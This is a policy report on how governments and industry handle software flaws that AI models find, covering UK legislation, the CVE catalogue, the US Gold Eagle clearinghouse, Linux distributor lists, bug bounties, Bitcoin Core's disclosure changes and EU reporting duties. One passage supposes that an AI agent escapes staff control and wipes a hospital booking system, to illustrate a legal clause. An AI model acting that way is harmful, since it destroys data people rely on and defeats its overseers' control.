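The government is also seeking some legal powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update security rules from 2018 for some digital companies and for operators of essential services, including energy, health, transport and drinking water. The bill passed the Commons on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee examined it in early September (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2025).

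In his October speech, Narayan promised changes to help officials identify serious AI incidents and near misses and review what went wrong. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that a reporting duty might fall only on victims, such as hospitals, and not on the companies whose models caused the harm.

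Narayan argued that much of the technology Britain depends on comes from abroad, and that if the state can't control it, neither can the people the state represents. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but said Britain would also rely on its scientific expertise. His argument explains why Britain might want powers over foreign developers, but it doesn't address Polo's complaint that his announcement included no such powers.

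A week later the government partly answered her. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, would follow after consultation with industry. The government also planned to share information internationally only within the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States.

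Commentators disagree about how much power the new clause gives. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Jack Miller, chief technology officer of a security company, thinks it does too little. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself.

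They could both be right, because a power can be broad but rarely apply. Suppose staff at the hospital lose control of an AI agent and it wipes the booking system. By Miller's account, the government could demand to know what happened. If an engineer stopped the agent before it wiped the system, the hospital would not have to report anything. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to reply in writing.

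The Lords added the clause, MPs debated it in late November, and the bill was still before Parliament. On Miller's reading, the clause would not give AISI what it lacked in September, because the power depends on an incident and AISI needs the model before one happens. On Smith's broader reading, Britain might be able to demand a test, but would still have to enforce the demand against a foreign company whose government might object.

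### What Britain can negotiate

AISI's expertise gives companies and governments a reason to keep it involved, and probably helped Narayan in October. Developers benefit when skilled outside testers find problems before customers do. Since December 2025, AISI has also co-ordinated an international network on AI measurement whose members include the United States and the EU, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

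*Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that countries in Britain's position negotiate guarantees of access. Britain would need one from each developer and another from the US government, which could stop a developer from keeping its promise but whose permission alone wouldn't oblige a developer to share anything. The guarantees could set a minimum testing time, such as the EU code's 20 business days, and require written reasons for withholding a model. They would make a refusal more embarrassing and easier for Parliament to notice, but probably wouldn't prevent one if US officials thought their country's security was at stake.

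AISI keeps what it has already learned, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly. The institute estimates that the leading models' capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they more than doubled between April, when it tested Mythos Preview, and the September launch of Mythos 5.1, which it did not get to test.

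## US government programmes for flaws: the CVE catalogue and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue is a public list of software flaws. It can include flaws found by an AI model such as Mythos, by British officials in a hackathon or by a student working by hand. The US government pays for the catalogue, but hundreds of companies, open-source projects and public bodies around the world write its entries. In July 2026 the government launched a second scheme, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, to check and sort the flaws that AI models find.

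### How a flaw gets its number

MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, started the CVE catalogue in 1999. At the time, security products used different names for the same flaw, so a customer with two warnings could not tell whether they had one problem or two.

The CVE programme published more than 40,000 records in 2024, far too many for one office to write, so it shares the work among CVE numbering authorities. There were about 450 of these in spring 2025. Most are software makers, such as Microsoft and Google, that number the flaws in their own products. Authorities join voluntarily, pay no fee and must have a public disclosure policy.

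Suppose the maintainer of the hospital's file-unpacking library has confirmed the missing length check. The maintainer is not a numbering authority, so they have to request a number from one that covers the library. This might be GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source code and numbers flaws in the projects it hosts. If no authority covers the library, MITRE assigns the number.

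The authority first decides whether the defect counts as a vulnerability, and whether it is one flaw or several. Two defects that the maintainer could fix separately normally get two numbers. The authority then reserves a number, which the maintainer can use privately while preparing the patch. The catalogue shows only that the number is reserved until the flaw becomes public, when the authority publishes the record with a description, the affected versions and a link to more information.

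| Body | Role in the CVE programme |
|---|---|
| Numbering authorities | Decide what counts as a vulnerability in the software they cover, assign numbers and write records |
| Roots | Recruit, train and oversee groups of numbering authorities |
| MITRE | Runs the systems, acts as secretariat and top-level root, and numbers flaws that no other authority covers |
| CVE Board | Approves the rules and sets strategy; its members come from industry, universities and government, and elect new members |
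| CISA | Pays MITRE under a contract, sits on the board and oversees authorities for industrial equipment and medical devices |

A software maker that disagrees with a record first asks the publishing authority to correct or withdraw it. If that fails, the maker can take the complaint to the authority's root and then to the top-level root. A record can also carry a "disputed" tag, which warns readers that the parties disagree.

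In 2023 Daniel Stenberg found that someone had obtained a CVE number for an old bug in curl that he did not consider a security flaw. He asked MITRE to reject the record, but MITRE kept it and marked it as disputed. In January 2024 curl became a numbering authority, so the project now makes the first decision about flaws in its own code. This protects maintainers from mistaken records, but it also gives software makers the first say on reports that might embarrass them, so the option to escalate a dispute matters for finders as well as makers.

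### Severity scores and the backlog

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, builds on the CVE catalogue. Its analysts add the type of defect, a machine-readable list of affected products, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects, among other things, whether an attacker can reach the software over a network, whether they need a password and how much damage they could do. A hospital's security scanner can compare the product list with the software installed on the hospital's machines. Without that list, the scanner may miss that a flaw affects the hospital's booking system.

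The scores are only as accurate as the information behind them. The NVD's analysts first gave Stenberg's disputed bug 9.8 out of 10, then cut it to 3.3 after he complained.

In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced its analysis of new records, and a backlog built up. By March 2025 it was back to its earlier speed, but the number of new records had risen by 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every record promptly. It now prioritises flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical. It also stopped routinely adding its own score when a numbering authority had already supplied one.

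This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it removes a check on software makers, which often score the severity of their own flaws and have a reason to understate it. A small software library used mainly by private hospitals could also fall outside all three priorities until somebody attacks it.

### The contract that nearly lapsed

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE Board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. The existing records would have remained available, but it was unclear who would run the systems for assigning new numbers. At the last moment, CISA extended the contract for 11 months.

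The board could approve rules for hundreds of numbering authorities, but it did not control the funding. On 16 April some of its members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit intended to end the catalogue's dependence on a single government. The following month the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database.

In September 2025 CISA argued that government should keep funding and leading the catalogue, because private funders could have conflicts of interest. It also promised to involve more international partners and consider other sources of money. CISA's concern is reasonable, since the companies with the most money to contribute also make much of the software in the catalogue. But the near-lapse had just shown the risk of relying on one funder, and a foundation with many contributors, including governments, could reduce both problems.

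The catalogue continued after the 11 months ended in March 2026. The Chrome flaw that OpenAI reported to Google in July, for example, received a CVE number. MITRE still runs the programme, the board approves its rules and CISA funds it.

### When a record becomes a duty

CISA requires federal civilian agencies to fix flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which it began in November 2021. A CVE record alone does not oblige anyone to fix a flaw. CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. The directive that created the catalogue normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a recent flaw after CISA added it.

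CISA released Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, eight days after President Trump's executive order on AI required it to issue new directives. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* reports that CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on how fast people find and exploit flaws. Agencies must now decide what to repair first based on whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain.

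The answers can differ between two copies of the same program. If attackers are exploiting the missing length check, a booking system that patients reach over the internet needs urgent repair, while a copy on an isolated training computer can wait longer, even though the flaw has the same severity score in both.

The duty binds federal civilian agencies, so a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to rank its repairs this way. A private hospital with the same booking system would not, and neither would a military one, because CISA's directives do not cover the Pentagon's systems. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, still recommends that companies use the directive to decide what to fix first.

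Even agencies that are required to meet CISA's deadlines may miss them. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that CISA's list has more than 1,600 entries and that agencies are missing its deadlines, but he doesn't say how many they miss. CISA cannot fine late agencies, and its deadlines do not provide them with more engineers to do the work.

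An agency that installs a patch on the day it comes out can still be too late. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant said that exploits were appearing an average of seven days before patches.

### Gold Eagle's path from report to repair

The executive order gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to find and validate flaws, coordinate repairs and patch distribution, and keep different teams from scanning the same code. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could choose to take part.

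The 30 days ended on 2 July, and the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July. It said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank flaws, using the government's "existing authorities and resources". The order provided no new money and made its implementation depend on available funds.

Officials have described the path of a report in slightly different ways. At the launch, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had helped build the part that receives reports. He described the university's existing platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), as the hub for coordinating work on flaws and sharing information about them. CERT/CC, part of the institute, already used VINCE for coordinated disclosure.

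CISA gave more detail a month later. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle first screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. But a spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in the reports and use AI to analyse and rank them for CERT/CC.

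The order of the steps affects where people should send reports and who sees them first. CISA partly settles this in its guidance by telling people to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", while Gold Eagle handles AI-generated reports in bulk. A researcher who uses a model to find one flaw and then confirms it by hand could reasonably use either.

According to CISA, a bank that scanned 200 open-source libraries with Mythos could submit all its findings to Gold Eagle. Software would discard any that other members had already reported and check the rest. If the finding about the missing length check passed, CERT/CC could open a case and contact the library's maintainer. Gold Eagle would then help get the finished patch to the hospitals and other organisations that need it.

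Officials also plan to look for flaws themselves. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that they would use closed models, including Mythos, which the government had let Anthropic restore only two weeks earlier.

### The case for removing duplicate work

A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would make sure "resources are not being wasted" on scanning for or fixing the same flaws. A team of government and industry engineers would then rank the flaws and help repair them.

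Sharing verification could save money and maintainers' time. Suppose five companies scan the hospital's library and all find the missing length check. If an expert takes two hours at $100 an hour to verify the flaw, verifying it five times costs $1,000 and verifying it once costs $200. The maintainer also answers one message instead of five, which is probably worth more, since volunteers' time is scarcer than the companies' money. Even with scans from only one company, Anthropic had to lower three of its published totals in the autumn after finding duplicates.

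Some of the scheme's critics accept this argument. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could offer "real value" if it checked findings before they reached maintainers, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the clearinghouse could particularly help local governments and other small operators that can't find flaws on their own.

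The government may be most useful after a patch exists. It knows more than most companies about which systems foreign spies and criminals are targeting, so it can tell a water utility which of 50 available patches to install first. For industrial equipment that is hard to patch, it could suggest another way to reduce the risk. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, called telling people what action to take "a really important role for the government".

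### Whether it can handle the volume

Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scans only among its members. Moussouris pointed out that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought the government would do better to start by coordinating its own agencies' scans.

Lorenc also expected most finders to go to the software's maker first and use the clearinghouse when a flaw "needs national coordination". Coordinating the response to such flaws might suit the clearinghouse better than handling every AI-generated report. When thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities use a library with a flaw, someone has to contact many organisations at once, which one volunteer maintainer can hardly do.

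Experts disagree about how much help anyone needs with validation. Lorenc said that users of Mythos and similar models had become much better at separating real flaws from false alarms. Anthropic's dashboard supports his claim, showing that outside firms confirmed nearly all the open-source candidates they reviewed. But even an accurate model can create a lot of repeated work for maintainers.

Checking reported flaws takes people as well as software. Moussouris said CERT/CC did not have the money for enough analysts, and that reports could wait for weeks or months. In early November Anthropic alone had about 31,600 candidate flaws in open-source software that outside firms had not reviewed. At two hours each, reviewing them would take about 35 years for one analyst working 1,800 hours a year. Automation could shorten this considerably, but CERT/CC would still have to contact maintainers and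 settle disagreements.

Krell said that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck", because security teams already had more repairs than they could finish before AI added more. A better ranking would help teams choose which flaws to repair first, but it would not let them repair more. Gold Eagle's engineers could increase the number of repairs if they write patches for overstretched open-source projects. The launch announcement did not specify how many engineers there would be or which projects they would help.

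### Why the Treasury?

Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which may explain why Trump put the Treasury in charge. The department also knows the financial industry well. But Moussouris argued that disclosure depends on trust built over decades, and that CERT/CC and CISA have that trust with researchers and software makers, while the Treasury does not.

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for a new scheme. He said Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and that the administration should restore the agency's staff and relationships. CISA had lost many employees under Trump, and the administration had frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators.

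Stamos is right that a new name doesn't replace lost staff. But CISA helps run Gold Eagle, and the reports go through a platform CISA already supports, so the government has not built an entirely separate system. Stamos also said that the private sector was "doing a great job" and that the government didn't need to step in. His company sells security services, and Lorenc's company runs one of several industry schemes that overlap with Gold Eagle. Noah Ringler, a former head of AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned why the government had not put more resources into existing programmes.

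### Unpatched flaws in one place

A central store of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker. Moussouris asked why anyone would break into more than a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The CVE catalogue is a less valuable target because a reserved number contains no details of the flaw, and the hundreds of numbering authorities mostly keep those details themselves.

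The danger would grow as Gold Eagle gained members and improved its checking, because its store of flaws would become more complete and more reliable. At the launch, officials said they were still building a system to send details of flaws to members without leaks, although the clearinghouse was already receiving reports. They did not explain how long it would keep the details, or whether a member bank could see flaws in another company's products.

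In late November 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes unit took some systems offline after an intruder got into them. The CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. None of these incidents is known to have involved Gold Eagle, whose reports go through a university's platform. But the breaches make it harder for a company to assume that a flaw will stay secret once the government has it.

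Companies may also worry about what the government will do with a flaw. An earlier CISA directive ordered agencies to accept outside bug reports. According to Bradbury's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*, CISA promised at the time not to pass the bugs it collected to the process that lets intelligence officials keep flaws for their own use. The White House made no such promise when it launched Gold Eagle, although the order had given the NSA a consulting role.

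### What a company risks by reporting

A company that reports an unpatched flaw in its own product gives the government evidence that a regulator or a court might later use against it. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how companies would be protected. He wanted clearer safeguards for those that report flaws voluntarily.

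The main existing protection for companies that share information about cyber threats and defences is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields them from some lawsuits, limits how regulators can use what they share, and lets competitors cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether their participation in Gold Eagle qualifies for these protections, and suggests that a contract could fill any gaps.

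The act is also temporary. A senior official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress has since extended it only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives passed a further extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. It is hard for a company's lawyers to give firm advice about a programme whose main legal protection may end within days.

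### Open rules and closed ones

Anyone can look up which organisations assign CVE numbers, read the rules they follow and see which records are disputed. Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to name the companies in Gold Eagle, describing them only as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". Biometric Update notes that the order sets up no public governance structure, reporting mechanism or independent oversight for the clearinghouse. The order also leaves open what happens when a company wants to delay disclosure and other members want a warning.

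Some of the difference is justified. Most CVE records describe flaws that are already public, while Gold Eagle handles flaws that nobody has patched. A list of members could also help attackers choose targets. The Treasury could still publish who makes the final decision about a report, what a member must do to join, how long Gold Eagle keeps the details of a flaw and when it tells the software's maker.

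Publishing results would not reveal much either. The announcements in July and August did not include the number of reports received, duplicates removed or flaws repaired. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline early, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful baseline would include the average time from report to patch and how many maintainers already knew of the flaw. The Treasury could publish both without naming a product. Anthropic, a private company with less obligation to the public than the Treasury, publishes counts of its reports and patches on its dashboard.

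The two programmes can both involve CERT/CC, which is itself a CVE numbering authority. If CERT/CC published a record about the hospital's library that the maintainer thought was wrong, the maintainer could dispute it and escalate the complaint. But the bank would have no published way to challenge Gold Eagle if it wrongly discarded the bank's report as a duplicate, and the maintainer might never hear of the missing length check.

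## Sector-led disclosure: open-source projects, bug bounties and industry sharing centres

Programmers and companies were warning each other privately about software flaws long before the US Treasury set up Gold Eagle. Their schemes depend on agreement among participants, and none can fine a member or order anyone to install a patch.

### A private list for Linux distributors

The hospital's free library also reaches users through Linux distributions, operating systems that combine Linux with thousands of other programs. Each distributor has to adapt and test a patch before its users can install it. If the library's maintainer published a flaw without warning, every distributor would start this work on the day attackers learned of it.

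The security project Openwall runs two private mailing lists that give operating system distributors advance notice of security flaws before they are made public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 members of the Linux list, among them Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon and Microsoft. The second, wider list adds four other operating systems, including FreeBSD.

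Suppose the maintainer has a patch ready on 1 March. If the engineer who found the flaw emails the Linux list that day, they can propose a publication date no later than 15 March, because Openwall allows an embargo of at most 14 days and prefers less than seven. On the agreed day, the engineer must post enough detail on a public list, oss-security, for everyone else to fix the flaw. They may hold back a working exploit for longer, usually up to 30 days. The 14-day limit is compatible with the customary 90-day deadline because it normally covers only the last stage, after the maintainer has written the patch.

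A distributor must meet nine criteria to join the list. It needs users outside its own organisation, which rules out a hospital or ministry with an in-house version of Linux. It also needs at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw's publication, since a distributor that takes months would gain little from two weeks' notice. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in oss-security, must vouch for the applicant.

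Applicants apply on oss-security, where anyone can comment, and the lists' administrator subscribes the successful ones. In 2014 he turned down Qlustar, a version of Linux for computer clusters, because he was not convinced that membership would significantly benefit its users. He admitted Amazon at about the same time. Roland (2014) wrote for Qlustar in *Request for linux-distros list membership* that the reasoning was fair and that he might apply again. Qlustar could not appeal to a higher body, but it could answer the objection in public. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discusses applications to its access programme as openly.

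During an embargo, members may not tell anyone outside their distribution's team about the flaw, including customers and colleagues elsewhere in the company. Governments therefore learn nothing from the list before publication unless the finder agrees. A member that leaks must tell the finder and the list at once, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak. Openwall's rules set no penalty for leaks, although the administrator controls subscriptions and could remove a member.

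### Warnings between banks

Banks run a lot of software that they cannot repair themselves. In 1999 US financial firms set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), after a presidential directive encouraged critical industries to create such centres. The non-profit has members in many countries, including banks, insurers and payment companies. They pay fees based on their size, warn each other about attacks and flaws, and share ways to limit the damage.

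Members label their warnings under the Traffic Light Protocol, which many security teams use. Red restricts a warning to the people who receive it directly. Amber also allows sharing with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter version excludes clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows publication. Messages on Openwall's lists count as amber, but recipients may not tell anyone outside their distributor's team.

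Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality rules in May, so a bank that found the missing length check with Mythos could warn other banks through FS-ISAC. Before a patch exists, the most useful warning might be advice to block compressed files from unknown sources, without revealing where the flaw is. The other banks could then protect themselves, and a leaked warning would be of little use to an attacker.

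FS-ISAC decides which firms qualify for membership and can expel those that break its rules. But leaks are hard to trace once people at thousands of firms have read a warning. Central banks and supervisors have a separate forum instead of ordinary membership, and FS-ISAC also works with the US Treasury. Members can contribute anonymously, so officials may hear of a flaw without learning which bank has it. Banks would probably share less if a warning could lead to an inspection. The temporary 2015 act that protects companies reporting to Gold Eagle also covers much of this private sharing, so banks would lose that protection too if Congress let the act lapse.

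### Rewards for finders

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report flaws. The company publishes which of its systems they may test, what they may not do and how much it pays for each level of severity. Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne, whose staff check reports before passing them on. The finder usually needs the company's consent to publish, so a company can pay for a report and leave the flaw unpatched without facing a disclosure deadline like Project Zero's.

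Nearly anyone can open an account on a bug bounty platform, though the platform's clients may limit their programmes to people they invite. The platform can ban a finder, and a client can exclude one from its own programme. A finder who thinks a client has wrongly rejected a report can ask the platform to mediate, but the client pays the platform. A government that is not itself a client learns what clients choose to tell it.

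AI models have sharply increased the number of bug reports. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) gives the platforms' own figures. HackenProof, which specialises in cryptocurrency, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Immunefi received 136% more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and HackerOne's submissions rose by 22% in one quarter. Several platforms say the surge began in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

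HackenProof says that AI now triages 70% of its reports without human help, and it wants to reach 85% by the end of the year. That leaves about 1,800 reports a month for people to check, fewer than the roughly 2,500 that arrived in December. Automation may therefore have offset the whole increase in reports, provided it does not discard genuine flaws. HackenProof could test this by having people recheck a random sample of the reports its AI rejects.

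HackerOne uses AI agents more narrowly, to close spam, duplicates and other clear cases. It has also enlarged its triage team and given clients more control over how many reports their public programmes receive. Since the third quarter it has required finders to prove their identity before submitting anything. This discourages spammers but excludes finders who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

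In October the developers of Firedancer, software for the cryptocurrency network Solana, began to charge for reports. A researcher who wants a bounty must first destroy one unit of Solana's currency, and loses it even if the report describes a real flaw that someone else had already reported. If the unit were worth $100 and the reward $5,000, a report would be worth sending only if it had more than a 2% chance of earning the reward. That stops people from submitting hundreds of guesses. Nobody receives the fee, so the developers can't profit from it by rejecting good reports. But as more people search with the same models, careful researchers will more often lose the fee because someone else reported the flaw first.

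Most open-source maintainers have no platform staff to help them. In late July, volunteers calling themselves the Bitcoin Red Team used AI models to scan 390 Bitcoin-related projects in 27.5 hours. According to *Bitcoin is under siege*, a post on the personal blog dpc.pw, they reported 4,962 candidate flaws, of which they had reproduced only about a fifth. The team had 16 people, according to the newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust. At two hours per candidate, checking every one would take the whole team more than 15 weeks of full-time work. The non-profit OpenSats offered to fund people who search for flaws, including the cost of running the models, but searching was already the fastest step.

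### A year of secrecy at Bitcoin Core

Bitcoin Core is a program that many nodes, the computers in the Bitcoin network, use to check and relay transactions. Antoine Poinsot, one of its developers, announced a disclosure policy in 2024. The table follows the rules in the project's *Security Advisories* as of early September 2026.

| Severity | Example | When the project published details |
|---|---|---|
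| Low | A crash that is extremely hard to cause | Two weeks after releasing a major version with the fix |
| Medium | A delay of up to 10 minutes in receiving new transaction records | Two weeks after support ended for the last affected version, about a year after the fix |
| High | A remote crash that could take many nodes offline | As for medium |
| Critical | Theft of coins, or creation of coins outside the rules | Case by case |

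A flaw in how Bitcoin Core checked transaction scripts went through the whole process from private report to public disclosure. The Block's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high severity memory bug months before public disclosure* (2026) states that Cory Fields, a researcher at MIT, reported it privately on 2 November 2024. Four days later the developer Pieter Wuille posted a fix. Anyone can read changes to Bitcoin Core's code, so he gave this one a title about debug logging to avoid alerting attackers. The fix reached users in April 2025. Support for the last vulnerable versions ended in April 2026, and the project disclosed the flaw in May, 18 months after Fields reported it.

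### How rediscovery weakens an embargo

An embargo protects users only until an attacker finds the flaw independently. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding it each month, the flaw has an 89% chance of staying secret for a year. If the monthly chance of discovery is 20%, the flaw has only a 7% chance of staying secret that long.

Secrecy also prevents maintainers from explaining why an update is urgent. For example, if 60 out of 100 nodes update as soon as the maintainers publish the flaw and its patch, and the other 40 wait a year, immediate publication exposes 40 nodes for 12 months, or 480 node-months. If nobody updates during a year-long embargo, all 100 nodes are exposed from the month an attacker finds the flaw.

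| Chance per month that an attacker finds the flaw | Expected exposure with a year-long embargo | Exposure with immediate publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 node-months | 480 node-months |
| 8% | 473 node-months | 480 node-months |
| 20% | 827 node-months | 480 node-months |

The embargo is far safer than publication when the flaw is hard to find and far worse when it is easy, and the two policies break even at about an 8% monthly chance of discovery. The example is crude because it leaves out operators who update during an embargo for other reasons, which makes the embargo safer than the table suggests. It also leaves out published flaws that attackers ignore, which makes publication safer. Maintainers still have to estimate how soon attackers will find the flaw and how many users will install the patch.

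AI models make it more likely that an attacker will rediscover a flaw. The attacker can ask a model to search the program for flaws, or to check each new code change for disguised repairs. In his announcement of the new policy, quoted by In Bitcoin We Trust, Poinsot said language models had made both much easier. The second method is a particular problem for the old policy, because a fix like Wuille's was public for months before users received it.

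Direct evidence of rediscovery is harder to find than the argument suggests. Independent finders did cut short the embargo on the Linux flaw Dirty Frag. In Bitcoin We Trust also claims that attackers found and exploited a flaw in BTCPay Server, a program for accepting Bitcoin payments, within days of the Red Team's private report. The timing is consistent with either independent discovery or a leak.

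### The change of October 2026

Poinsot proposed the new rule on 16 October and the project adopted it on 22 October, according to iProUP's *Bitcoin cambia sus reglas de seguridad a causa de la IA* (2026). During triage, maintainers can now classify a flaw as easily discoverable if someone could find it with minimal effort, for example with a simple request to a language model. The classification doesn't depend on whether the person who reported the flaw used AI. The maintainers then fix every major version they still support, release the updates as soon as possible and publish the details at the same time. According to the new policy, an embargo on such a flaw "achieves little, but it delays the availability of a fixed release".

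The developers used the faster route almost immediately. BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin-Schock* reports that on 23 October they confirmed a flaw that let attackers crash nodes running on Windows, macOS or BSD, and that they released updates on 27 October. An automated AI analysis had found this flaw and two others, and a human developer had checked the results. An AI tool called Loupe later found that an attacker could stall a node for more than a dozen seconds with a single message. UA.News' *Bitcoin Core fixes AI-discovered node-stalling vulnerability* reports that the developers rated this flaw medium severity and easy to detect, and released fixed versions. Under the old rules, they would have kept its details secret for about a year.

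Bitcoin Core still discloses harder flaws on the old timetable. On 10 November it disclosed three flaws that it had fixed in October 2025, one of which a researcher had reported that April. Support for the last vulnerable version had ended exactly two weeks before the disclosure, according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core discloses three patched security flaws, including high-severity mining bug* (2026).

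The classification is the weak point in the new policy because it depends on predicting what future models will be able to find. Models improve so quickly that a flaw no public model can find in November may be easy to find by the following summer, months before its embargo ends. Maintainers could run the strongest public models on the affected code during triage, then retest every embargoed flaw whenever a better model appears.

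Some open-source maintainers go further and treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. They remove revealing details from the description of the fix and release the fix at once. This way they don't have to predict how soon an attacker will find the flaw, but the rule is too broad. If an expert spent weeks steering a model towards a subtle flaw, an attacker with the same model might not find it soon.

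### Operators who update late

Bitcoin Core does not update itself, so publishing a flaw quickly also informs attackers while many nodes are still vulnerable. When the project disclosed Fields's flaw in May 2026, about 43% of nodes still ran vulnerable versions, according to TodayOnChain, which summarises reporting by The Block. In 2024, Protos' *No auto-update in Bitcoin Core means 13% of nodes could crash* reported that 13.7% of 18,843 nodes were open to a remote crash more than a year after the fix. If 80 of the 100 nodes in the earlier example updated late, immediate publication would result in 960 node-months of exposure, and the embargo would be safer even if the flaw had a 20% chance of being rediscovered each month.

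Those figures are also evidence against long embargoes. Operators had 13 months to install the fix for Fields's flaw, and more than four in ten had not done so, perhaps partly because nobody could tell them why it mattered. A public warning gives operators a reason to update quickly, but it helps much less when the patch is incomplete. One of the flaws disclosed in October can still affect some 32-bit systems and nodes that use an old disk format, even after the update, BTC-ECHO reports. Their operators may have to replace equipment, and attackers can read about the flaw in the meantime.

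Because the new policy speeds up publication, the people who repair the software must prepare and test a fix for several versions within days. Previously, they could include it in the next major release. Openwall's lists are also short of people. Members divide the work, with Red Hat leading on developing fixes and Ubuntu on reviewing them, but several backup roles are vacant, including the one for developing fixes. Companies that profit from free software could fill these roles with paid staff.

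Large distributors with paid security teams can also meet the entry rules more easily, so they get the early warnings. A small project that rebuilds another distribution normally has to wait for publication, as do its users. Bitcoin Core's new rule removes this kind of advantage sooner for easily discoverable flaws, because everyone outside the project gets the patch and the details together.

Nobody can do much when a community breaks its own rules. Bitcoin Core's policy required the project to announce publicly, with each new major version, how many flaws it had fixed and how serious they were. In April 2026 the project forgot the announcement for version 31.0. The developer darosior (2026), in *doc*, publicly acknowledged this and proposed adding the step to the release checklist, which was a reasonable response to a small lapse. A deliberate leak from a distributors' list would be harder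 to handle, because removing the distributor would also delay patches for its users.

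## The European Union's reporting duties for software makers and AI developers

A company that sells software in the EU must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product. This duty comes from Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), which the EU adopted in October 2024. Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the act will apply from 11 December 2027. EU countries can fine a company that fails to report, whereas Openwall can only remove a distributor that breaks the rules of its mailing lists.

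Developers of the most capable AI models also have duties under another EU law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

### What a maker must report

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which range from computer programs to baby monitors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The reporting duty applies to products already on sale and continues after the maker stops supporting them, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations*. Makers don't have to search their old products for past attacks, or report an exploited flaw if they knew about the exploitation before 11 September.

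A flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Makers must also report severe incidents. An incident is severe if it harms or could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could put malicious code into the product or its users' networks. For example, an attacker might insert malicious code into the updates a maker sends to customers.

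| Report | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation | Within 24 hours of learning of the incident |
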